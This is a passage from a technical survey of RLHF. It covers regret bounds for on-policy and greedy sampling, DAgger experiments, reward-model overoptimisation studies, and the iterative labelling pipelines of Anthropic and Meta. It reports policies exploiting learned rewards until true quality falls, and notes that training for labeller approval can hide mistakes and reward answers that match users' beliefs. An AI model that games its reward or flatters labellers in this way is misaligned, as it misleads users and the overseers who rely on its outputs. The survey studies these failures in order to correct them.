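Greedy sampling also has a guarantee when no reward function can explain the labeller's preferences (for example, when they are cyclic). The learner estimates the probability that the labeller prefers one response to another, and chooses the policy that does best against its strongest opponent when the penalty applies to both. The original bound contains a factor of e^(9η), about 8100 at η = 1. Wang and colleagues reduce this to e^(3η), about 20.

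#### When a bonus does better

Wang and colleagues also analyse an optimistic version for comparisons. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order ηd or √(dN), whichever is smaller. This bound does not grow exponentially with η, so greedy sampling has the better guarantee only if e^(2η) ln N is below d. Over 5000 rounds, d would have to exceed about 63 for η = 1 and about 3400 for η = 3.

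*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimistic rate is nearly the best possible in a simpler problem with K actions, no prompts and numerical rewards. Over N rounds, the paper's optimistic algorithm has regret of order ηK ln²N, and no algorithm can guarantee much less than ηK ln N. Once η exceeds √(N/K), which is 500 for four actions and a million rounds, the penalty is too weak to help, and regret grows as √(KN), as it does without a penalty.

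Simulation results fit the general pattern but differ in the size of the gap between methods. In the original paper's test, with six actions and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than the optimistic methods. Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2000 in a problem with three prompts, three actions, five candidate reward functions and numerical rewards. Greedy sampling had much less regret at small and moderate η, but the optimistic method had less at large η, where a greedy policy can settle on a worse action. Both problems are too small to show how large η would have to be for the optimistic method to have less regret in a language model.

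### How each batch improves the next

Kim and colleagues prove an advantage for on-policy data by tracking how coverage changes during training. In the version of online DPO they study, the current policy produces both responses in each of n pairs, a labeller compares them, and DPO fits the next policy to that batch alone. Unlike DAgger, the method discards earlier batches, so the proof doesn't depend on regret over accumulated data.

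The policies are linear softmax policies,

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(θ·φ(x, y)),

where φ is a list of d known features and θ is a list of weights with length at most B. The target θ* gives the optimal penalised policy. Kim and colleagues measure progress by the distance r between θ and θ*, because they want the learner to match the target's whole distribution of responses, an aim they take from *Beyond RLHF* (2025).

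They also define coverage through features. C(r) is the largest factor by which the target's variance, in any combination of features, can exceed that of a policy within distance r of it. This factor is 1 at r = 0 and at most e^(2r) elsewhere, and it may be much smaller. After one batch, the new distance satisfies, with high probability,

(new distance)² ≤ (A/n) × C(r),

where A collects the remaining constants and logarithmic factors. As the policy approaches the target, C(r) shrinks, so the next batch is more informative. The table follows the bound with B = 5, C(r) = e^(2r) and A/n = 0.0005.

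| Batch | Distance before | C(r) | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 22,000 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 763 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 3.4 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 1.09 | 0.023 |

The distance then levels off at about 0.023, the sampling error of a single batch. With batches a third as large, the bound after the first batch would be above 5, so it would not guarantee any progress.

The general theorem has the same threshold. For any chosen q below 1, if the batch size exceeds order C(B)/q², then after N rounds the squared distance is at most the larger of two terms:

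B²/n and B²q^(2N),

leaving out d, the variance constant below and logarithmic factors. The second term shrinks exponentially. With q = 0.5, it falls to a quarter of its value every round.

#### Learners confined to the initial policy

A learner that only sees comparisons of the initial policy's responses can't improve its coverage. Kim and colleagues construct problems with one prompt and d possible responses where every such learner has an expected KL error of at least order C(B)/n, or 1/d² if that is smaller. The coverage factor C(B) multiplies the error however large n becomes. For on-policy DPO, it determines the minimum batch size but doesn't affect final accuracy.

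Suppose C(B) = 10,000 and B = 5, and ignore constants. The second column gives the number of comparisons a learner needs if it is confined to the initial policy.

| Target distance | Initial policy only | On-policy batch size | On-policy rounds | On-policy total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 million | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 250,000 | 6 | 1.5 million |

Both kinds of learner need about 10,000 comparisons before they learn anything reliable.

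#### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model and that the target is a linear softmax policy, though Kim and colleagues state that a target outside this class would only add an error term. It also requires a mild condition on how C(r) grows, which e^(2r) always satisfies. The fixed φ is a considerable simplification, because real language models change their features during training.

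The target policy's responses must also have a variance of at least λ in every combination of features. This rules out the case where a policy always gives one response and the labeller compares it with itself. As the learner approaches the target, its batches resemble the target's responses, so those responses must differ enough for comparisons to be informative. The required batch size is proportional to 1/λ. It also contains a factor of e^(4βB), which comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Kim and colleagues treat this factor as a constant by assuming that β is about 1/B.

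If C(r) grows faster than r², the learner can start with a large batch, shrink the next ones as coverage improves, and finish with another large batch for accuracy. The total is then about the size of the first and last batches combined.

Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that removes both C and λ from the bound and needs only two rounds. Half of its pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed design that varies the features in every direction. The design is again an exploration distribution, but computing it requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, whereas Foster and colleagues assume in their lower bounds that a learner can find responses only by sampling.

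### Experiments with on-policy batches

Kim and colleagues used reward models as the labellers in their experiments. In the first, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to choose between its responses. On-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO with five passes over the first round's comparisons levelled off early and then got worse. Both results are averages over five runs.

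The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The model scored 32.0 before this training and 41.3 after DPO with three passes over fixed comparisons.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| REBEL | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
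| REBEL with calibrated rewards | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

The steady gains of on-policy DPO fit the theory, but the comparison with fixed data doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. The on-policy learner received new labels every round, while the offline learner reused one set, so part of the gain may come from having more labels. The theorem predicts an advantage even when both learners have the same number of labels.

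REBEL's decline after the third round matches Kim and colleagues' prediction. REBEL measures its KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of a fixed reference policy. If each round finds the exact optimum for the same reward r, the policy after N rounds is proportional to π_ref × e^(Nηr), and it eventually gives only the highest-scoring response. The limit on the probability ratio rises from e^η to e^(Nη), so the penalty no longer keeps the policy near its original reference. Calibration subtracts part of the reward that the policy already reflects. However, the decline is only 0.9 points, and separate runs in Xie and colleagues' experiments on similar benchmarks differed by 3 to 4 points.

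### The rare response again

These guarantees are consistent with Xie and colleagues' problem, which has a common response and a rare, better one. Greedy sampling also starts at the reference policy, and if it breaks ties in favour of equal rewards, it can take as long as online DPO to sample the rare response. At β = 0.01, that takes about 134,000 rounds, with a total regret of about 50,000.

The greedy bound allows for this because its exponential factor at η = 100 is e^200, or about 10⁸⁷. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* leaves open whether an exponential factor is necessary. The two-response problem suggests that greedy sampling can't avoid one entirely, at least with unfavourable tie-breaking, since the expected wait for the rare response grows as e^(η/8). But e^(η/8) is far smaller than the bound's e^(2η), so the bound may be very loose.

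Kim and colleagues' theorem has the same difficulty, because the first batch has to be large enough for the initial policy to produce the rare response. They accept that this is unavoidable when sampling from that policy. The variance condition also nearly fails here. The target policy gives the common response a probability of only about e^(−37.5), so the variance of a feature that marks the rare response is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the required batch is extremely large.

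A strong penalty removes these problems by making the target easier. In the example with responses A and B, the optimal policy at η = 1 gives the worse response 97% of the time. A learner that matches it has no penalised regret, but its average reward is 0.027, compared with 1 for a policy that always answers B. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have optimal ordinary regret.

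The optimal penalised policy's average reward falls short of a comparator policy's by at most the comparator's KL divergence from the reference policy, divided by η. For the policy that always answers B, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For this bound alone to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, η has to be about 46, which makes e^η about 10²⁰. In this example η = 7 would be enough, but a developer who doesn't know the true rewards can't work that out in advance.

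## Experiments with a simulated expert or labeller

Games and simulators record the true cost or reward automatically, and experiments on text use a gold reward model in its place. Data from the current policy helped in these experiments whether the labels were actions, transitions or comparisons. The experiments support the rest of the theory less strongly, because those on text used small models and few rounds, and often changed the amount of data along with its source.

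### Expert actions in two video games

In their kart experiment, Ross and colleagues had a person supply the correct steering and trained a linear controller to predict it from a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. They ran DAgger and SMILe for 20 rounds each, with one lap per round, and counted the falls per lap. The game returned the kart to the middle of the track after each fall.

DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and stopped falling altogether after 15, while SMILe's still fell about twice per lap after 20. The cloned controller was the same kind as DAgger's and had as much data, so DAgger's advantage over it came from the choice of images to label. SMILe also collects labels on states that its own policies reach, but the bad policies in its final mixture still steer some of the time.

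In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, and each action was a choice of which of four buttons to press. Four linear classifiers, one per button, learned from 5000 labelled states per round for 20 rounds. The score was the average distance Mario covered on randomly generated stages before he died, ran out of time or finished. An average stage was 4200 to 4300 units long.

DAgger reached 2980 when the expert stopped controlling Mario after the first round, and 3030 when the expert's share of the steps halved every round. Cloning scored much lower and stagnated, partly because Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the demonstrations had no examples of getting free. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert labelled those states, and later policies learned from the labels to jump. Ross and colleagues suggest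 that the halving schedule did slightly better because an occasional expert action freed Mario, who otherwise stayed in one place while the dataset filled with similar images.

The gain was smaller in a third task, where a program read handwritten words one letter at a time and used its guess for the previous letter as an extra input. Accuracy was 82% without the previous letter, 83.6% after training with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changes at most 26 of the next input's 154 features and leaves the image of the next letter unchanged, so a policy influences its own inputs much less here than in the games.

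These results fit the theorem's explanation of why cloning fails. They don't test how cost grows with the horizon, because Ross and colleagues did not vary task length. The kart result also depended on a single linear controller having low hindsight error.

### A learned model of a helicopter

Two further predictions follow from the guarantee for learned models. A model fitted once to a fixed dataset can fail when the learned policy leaves that data, and a loop that stops collecting exploration data after the first round can settle on a mediocre policy. Ross and Bagnell tested both in a helicopter simulator with a 21-dimensional state and four controls. Their program was given the true cost function, fitted a linear model of the dynamics, and computed a controller for that model.

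They tried three exploration distributions: small random deviations from the desired flight path, flights by an expert controller, and expert flights with noise added to the controls. In the first task, the helicopter had to hover for 20 seconds while random forces pushed it. Each method received 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds when the controls acted immediately and 100 when they acted one step late. The delay makes the model class misspecified, because the next state depends on an earlier control setting that the current state doesn't record.

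The table gives the results for hovering, averaged over 20 random seeds.

| Method | Source of transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Exploration distribution only | Good with only one of the three distributions at each delay setting |
| Aggregation | Half exploration distribution, half current policy | Good with all three, and sooner |
| Abbeel and Ng's loop | Expert in the first round, then current policy only | Improved at first, then levelled off |

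In the second task, the helicopter had to fly four circles with its nose pointing at the centre. Each method received 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds. Aggregation again did well with every exploration distribution and beat the batch method, while Abbeel and Ng's loop improved only slightly.

Ross and Bagnell attribute the plateau to the lack of expert data after the first round. By the end of the hovering runs, the expert's transitions made up only 2% of that loop's data without the delay and 1% with it, so they could have little effect on the fitted model.

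Aggregation also produced a better hovering policy than the expert's. The expert controller used a linear approximation to the true dynamics that was accurate only near a perfect hover, and the random forces kept pushing the helicopter away from that state. The learned model fitted the states the helicopter reached.

### Comparisons of short video clips

Christiano and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. With 700 labels from the simulated labeller, the robot policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1400, they did slightly better than it, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. On Atari, the policies for Pong and BeamRider matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with 3300 labels. Those for Breakout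 and Space Invaders improved a lot but never reached that level.

One variation made the method non-interactive by collecting every label at the start of training. It used 700 labels per robot task, with results averaged over five runs, and 5500 per Atari game, with results generally averaged over three. The learned reward captured only part of the true reward, and the policies performed poorly. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. An untrained player loses points constantly and seldom scores, so early clips probably contained little evidence about scoring.

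This is good evidence for collecting comparisons throughout training, since the total number of labels was the same and the labeller made no errors. It is also an extreme case, because the first clips came from a randomly initialised policy. A language model usually starts the comparison loop after supervised training, when it can already write reasonable responses, so early comparisons should be more useful for it than they were for Pong.

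The standard method collected labels throughout training, at a rate that fell in inverse proportion to the number of steps so far, so each doubling of training time received about the same number of labels. It fitted three reward models and selected the pairs of clips on which their predictions disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. The rule also selects only among clips the policy has already produced, so unlike an exploration bonus, it does not lead the policy to new behaviour.

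Another variation replaced comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip. Numbers contain more information than comparisons, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the numbers hard to predict. On Atari, where they reduced rewards to their signs, neither kind of label was consistently better. Lower bounds proved for learners that receive numerical rewards still hold, but a particular learning method may use comparisons more effectively.

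They also had people label clips on the same tasks, so they could check the results against the true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot, where human labels did better. The instructions for that robot asked people to prefer clips where it stood upright, and this was a more useful signal than the true reward. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

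### Optimising a reward model that stays fixed

Researchers working on language models first measured what happens when the reward model is not refitted. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each.

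They used two optimisation methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Write d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy to the optimised one. The gold score, measured relative to the initial policy, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

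reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to the initial policy's level at 2 times the peak value of d for best-of-n and e times that value for reinforcement learning, or 4 times and about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1000 (KL of 5.9), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (KL of 10).

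Random errors in the learned reward alone would not explain the decline. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Responses whose learned reward is higher by 1 then have a true reward that is higher by 0.5 on average. Optimisation therefore raises the true reward half as much as the learned reward on average, and further optimisation does not lower it. For the true reward to fall, the errors must behave differently, for instance by growing as the policy moves away from the data.

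Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher one. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

A KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL from the initial policy, it raised the learned reward but did not measurably change the gold score, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. This result is compatible with the proofs for penalised policies, which use the penalty to limit how far the policy moves and don't imply that a penalised policy is better than an unpenalised one that has moved equally far.

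#### New samples without new labels

On-policy samples may help even if the labeller never sees them. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with one loss function, related to DPO's, and varied only the source of the responses. The offline version used a fixed set of labelled pairs, while the online version drew pairs from the current policy and used a learned preference model to choose the better response. They fitted that model to the same fixed comparisons, so the online version had no extra information from the labeller.

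A separate gold model judged the results on four datasets: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both versions eventually overoptimised. At the same KL from the initial policy, the online version generally won more comparisons against a fixed baseline, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The differences were largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Heavier tuning can't explain the online advantage, because the online results came from a single training setting, while the offline results came from a range of them.

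Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the narrower range nor the lower quality of the offline responses convincingly explained it, and larger policies did not remove it. Offline training worked better when the fixed responses came from a distribution close to the policy's starting point.

The offline policies were better than the online ones at picking the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. Across the experiments, these two abilities were only weakly correlated. A regret bound on predicted comparisons controls only how well a policy picks the preferred response. The result supports training a policy on its own samples, which Song and colleagues also recommend on theoretical grounds, but it doesn't test DAgger's remedy because the preference model never received new labels.

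### Retraining the reward model for four rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the whole comparison loop and varied its parts to find out whether repeated rounds remove overoptimisation or only postpone it.

The policy had 410 million parameters, the learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model chose the better one. A new reward model, initialised from the same pretrained model each round, was trained on the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then optimised the policy for 6000 steps, and every 300 steps the gold model scored the policy's responses to 2000 unseen instructions. Most results are averages over eight random seeds. Training and evaluating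 one configuration with one seed took about 53 hours, mostly on a single GPU, which helps explain the small models.

The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, a thousandth of the value in Xie and colleagues' XPO experiments. Guarantees that rely on a strong penalty therefore have little bearing on these runs, even allowing for differences in the scale of rewards. Policies could move very far from their starting point, with a KL above 200.

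After one round, the policy overoptimised so badly that its gold score fell below zero once its KL exceeded about 200. When each new round restarted from the initial policy, later reward models' scores agreed better with the gold model's on the responses the policy produced. The gold score at a given KL rose, and by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL.

#### Which comparisons to keep

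Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to build the reward model's dataset. The first kept only the latest 1000 comparisons. The second combined the comparisons from all rounds, as DAgger does, which gave 4000 in the fourth round. The third sampled 1000 comparisons from all rounds. In each case, the policy restarted from the initial model every round.

Concatenating everything worked best, most clearly at KL values between 50 and 200. In the last round it also had four times as much data as training on only the latest 1000 comparisons, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of keeping old comparisons. The equal-sized sample helps separate that effect from the effect of having more data.

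| Comparison | Number of labels | Main difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 with the latest labels against round 1 | 1000 and 1000 | Responses from an optimised policy or the initial one | Much better gold scores in round 4, with no collapse at high KL |
| Sample from all rounds against the latest labels | 1000 and 1000 | Old comparisons included or not | Slightly better with the sample |
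| All labels against the sample | 4000 and 1000 | Amount of data | Clearly better with all labels |

The first row is the best evidence here for DAgger's remedy in language models. Both reward models learned from the same number of comparisons, so the improvement must come largely from the policy that generated the responses. The version with the latest labels has only four seeds, but the version with the sample has eight and improves on the first round by a similar amount.

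The other two rows suggest that aggregation helped mainly by providing more data. The first round had 1000 comparisons, while reward models in the experiments of Gao and colleagues became useful only at about 2000. That threshold may not carry over, because the two experiments used different models and prompts, but a method that doubles its data in the second round has an obvious advantage at this scale. A developer has already paid for the old labels, so keeping them only adds training time. In a further test, allowing the sample to repeat an instruction made little difference.

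#### Combining reward models

A developer can combine the reward models from earlier rounds instead of combining the data. Wolf and colleagues averaged the models' scores, averaged their weights, and tried optimising the lowest score any model gave. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the latest model alone, but worse than training one model on all the data.

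Averaging scores and using the lowest score both improved considerably with 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round they came close to concatenation. Using the lowest score is a simple form of pessimism, because a response needs a high score from every model to do well. Larger reward models also generally performed better. The theory predicts this if a small model's hindsight error is part of the problem, though a larger model may also generalise better from the same comparisons.

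#### Restarting or continuing the policy

A developer who retrains the reward model can restart the policy from the initial model or continue from the last one. Restarting was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Both this run and its restarted counterpart sampled equally from all rounds of data, but the counterpart improved in every round.

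The planning error in the bound for reward models helps explain this failure. Wolf and colleagues report that long optimisation reduced the variety of the policy's responses. A policy that produces only a few kinds of response will rarely find better ones, even when the new reward model would score them highly. It also gives the labeller pairs of similar responses, which provide little information when compared. DAgger avoids this problem in principle because it fits each new policy to the whole dataset, regardless of what the last policy learned.

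They also tried a compromise that starts each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. This improved steadily over the four rounds but did not match restarting, and it could not recover the seeds that had overoptimised most. It did better with larger reward models. Both alternatives to restarting share a weakness with REBEL, which is that the KL penalty applies to the distance from the latest starting point, so the total distance from the initial model can grow every round.

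Restarting discards the previous optimisation each round, so the policy must regain any improvement within 6000 steps. Continuing might eventually produce a higher score with a better reward model and early stopping, but four rounds are too few to tell.

#### Why the gains slowed

Most methods improved little after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Average scores did not show the full extent of overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues put the learned and gold rewards on the same scale and compared their whole distributions. In each round, the two distributions first moved closer together, then diverged again at high KL. They diverged fastest in the first round.

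Later rounds should bring smaller gains with concatenation, because the second round doubles the dataset and the fourth adds only a third. The theory suggests three possible reasons for the remaining error. Four rounds may be too few for average regret to become small. A reward model with 70 million parameters may be unable to match one with 7 billion. In every round, the policy also trains for thousands of steps against a reward model whose newest data came from the previous policy, which creates a new mismatch before the next labels arrive. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but more frequent labelling would reduce the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's data.

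The loop also lacked a separate exploration distribution. The current policy generated both responses in every pair, so after the first round new data came only from optimised policies, much as in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter loop. Concatenation keeps the initial policy's comparisons, but they make up only a quarter of the data by the fourth round. A plateau in the gold score could mean that the policy was close to its limit or that it never generated the responses it needed to improve.

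Wolf and colleagues also discuss when repeated retraining converges to a reward model that would not change if refitted to responses from the policy trained with it. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't satisfy this condition, but DAgger's argument doesn't depend on convergence.

### Keeping the full history in later experiments

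A small follow-up in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) looked more closely at how much old data to keep. It used an artificial task in which the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space and the true reward has a single sharp peak. A small neural network learned the reward from its exact values at points the policy visited. The policy produced five new points in each of 4000 rounds, and the experimenters ran every setting with five random seeds.

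| Reward network | Data kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 32 units | Latest point only | Policy does not reliably reach the peak |
| Two layers of 32 units | Latest 50 or 500 points | Policy does not reliably reach the peak |
| Two layers of 32 units | All points | Policy approaches the peak |
| Two layers of 256 units | Latest 50 points | Policy largely avoids the failure |

Gauthier and colleagues describe a cycle in which the policy moves to a region where the learned reward is too high and new data correct the error, but by then the policy has found another such region. A network that trains only on recent points can also lose its earlier corrections. Training on the full history is close to Follow-the-Leader, whose regret bound depends on using the losses from every round and so doesn't apply with a short buffer.

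The result fits DAgger's use of aggregation, and the benefit of a larger network fits the role of hindsight error. But the full history contained 20,000 points by the end, 40 times as many as the largest buffer, so the variety and quantity of data again changed together. The network also learned from exact rewards, which give more information than comparisons would have.

The proposed remedy corrects the policy's objective and leaves the data unchanged. It lowers the score of responses that the reward model appears to score too high and raises the score of those it appears to score too low. One version calculates this correction using the simulated labeller. Another estimates it from how the reward model's predictions changed in its last update.

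They tested both on a language model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds of one prompt each. A separate model judged the answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Excluding ties, the version with the labeller's help won 63% of comparisons with standard training, and the version without it won 55%. The version with help has an unfair advantage because it uses the labeller's preferences to select responses. The version without help is more practical, but its gain is modest and comes from a single training run. The simulated labeller used in training rated responses by how probable they were under a frozen language model, whereas the final judge assessed truthfulness, so the test doesn't show how closely the policies matched the preferences they were trained on.

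*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a different change to the loop, using information from the policy to make lightweight updates to the reward model. Frequent updates could shorten the time a policy spends optimising against an outdated reward model.

### What a gold reward model cannot test

A gold reward model gives each response a fixed score, so good results with one don't show that the loop would work with people whose judgements vary.

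Simulated labels can instead be more reliable than the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold-model score as the preferred one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time and one that scores 5 higher wins 99.3% of the time, but in their labels both always win. If a learned reward ranks every pair correctly, multiplying all its values by 10 lowers the log loss further, so no finite reward function fits best. They rescaled the learned rewards afterwards using the gold model's probabilities. They had also tried sampling labels from those probabilities, but the results were noisier.

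A gold model can be wrong about what people want, too. It was trained on human comparisons of a limited range of responses, and an optimised policy may write text unlike any of them. If the gold model overrates long answers, a learned reward model that fits it well will do the same, and longer answers will look like a real improvement in the experiment. The gap between learned and gold rewards measures how closely one model matches the other, so it can be zero even when both are wrong.

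The gold scores in the four-round experiment also cover only responses that the policies produced, so they can't be used to measure how much reward the policies missed by never producing better ones. A gold model could help measure this loss if experimenters also used it to score answers from a stronger model or a person.

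## Human labels and deployed training pipelines

Deployed systems learn from people's judgements instead of a gold reward model's scores. Anthropic and Meta report applying DAgger's remedy by having people label the current policy's outputs, and one controlled test suggests that this works, as judged by labellers. But new labels correct only the mistakes that labellers notice, and training a policy to win their approval can make its mistakes harder to notice.

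### Retraining every week

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic ran the comparison loop on a 52-billion-parameter language model. Crowdworkers chatted with the model, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful one. The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used responses from the initial model. Another 52,000 used responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16, against a reward model fitted to earlier comparisons. Then, for about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly weekly and collected 22,000 comparisons of the new policies' responses.

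Anthropic trained each new reward model on the old and new comparisons together, and in each round it trained a new policy instead of continuing to train the last one. Wolf and colleagues later found in simulation that these two choices were the most reliable. To keep the responses varied, Anthropic also deployed several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies to one trained only on the first two batches, but the newer policies had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two policies that differed only in their reward models' training data, with all other settings equal. They trained the first reward model on 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses, and the second on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred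 the policy trained with the second reward model.

This is the best evidence from human labels that comparisons of an improved policy's responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons of the initial policy's. It doesn't separate the effect of the weekly updates from that of best-of-n sampling, which supplied a third of the second dataset. The judges were also crowdworkers, so the test measured crowdworkers' approval, and the judges may have shared the labellers' blind spots.

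The final reward model picked the preferred response in 74% of held-out pairs from the initial model, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from the weekly policies. Accuracy could have fallen even if the model was no worse on newer responses, because a perfect reward model would pick the preferred response only 67% of the time if the rewards in every pair differed by 0.7. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies during training did not match the reward model's predictions, which is a clearer sign of remaining error.

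Meta followed a similar schedule for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). It collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions with RLHF. Before training each new version, it gathered comparisons of the latest version's responses to keep the reward model accurate on them. The two responses in a pair came from different model variants. Meta included the previous version partly to check that the latest version was better.

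Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. It kept the public data because the data did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. An exploration distribution has a similar purpose, but these datasets are not guaranteed to cover a good policy.

*Llama 2* also reports that, up to the third version, Meta fine-tuned each policy only on the highest-scoring responses from the previous version. The third version was worse than earlier ones at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. This is more direct evidence for aggregating the policy's own training data, as DAgger does, than for aggregating comparisons.

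The measured gains depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored its chat model above ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters preferred the largest model's responses 36% of the time and ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time, and called the remaining 31.5% ties. The human test used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

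Meta did not report a policy trained for the same number of rounds against a reward model that received no new labels. The steady improvement is consistent with DAgger's remedy, but larger datasets and changes in the training method could also explain it. Outsiders can't easily run this comparison because the data and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results are not fully public, as *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes.

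### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind user-created AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. In each cycle, it sampled conversations with the deployed model, paid annotators to compare responses, trained reward models and then trained the next version.

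Meta selected which user conversations to label. It removed near-duplicate prompts, limited any one character to 3% of the conversations, and required at least 10% to be opening turns. It also dropped pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to rely on those features.

The compared responses came from a pool of policies or from a model that rewrote responses by following expert-written prompts. Annotators also rewrote poor responses themselves. Both kinds of rewriting can introduce responses that the current policy would rarely produce, which is the purpose of an exploration distribution. A rewritten response is also similar to an expert action.

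The table compares the three pipelines.

| | Bai and colleagues | *Llama 2* | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Roughly weekly for five weeks | Weekly label batches, five RLHF versions | 15 versions in about 20 months |
| New comparisons | Several recent policies | Latest policy and other variants | Pool of policies and rewritten responses |
| Other data | All earlier comparisons | Earlier comparisons and public datasets | Accumulated internal and user conversations |
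| Controlled test | Equal-sized datasets, same settings | None for the reward-model updates | Randomised tests of whole releases |

After the public launch, Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen groups of users for seven days each. Seven increased both the breadth and the depth of engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the new releases caused the increase. But each release combined new data, new reward models and other changes, and no group received a model trained without the new comparisons, so the tests can't isolate the effect of those comparisons. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of conversation quality, because people may keep chatting for reasons that have little to do with it.

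### How well labellers agree

DAgger's sixth assumption is that the expert is fixed and competent, and the version for comparisons requires at least a consistent labeller. Bai and colleagues checked about 320 comparisons and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63%, compared with 50% by chance. They hadn't screened crowdworkers for agreement, and the pool of workers changed during the project. In Meta's human tests, agreement between raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and was lower when the two models were of similar quality.

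Random disagreement of this kind is manageable because the Bradley-Terry model allows for it and more labels average it out. Errors in a consistent direction are worse. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's comparison data and found that labellers were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

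### Answers that become harder to check

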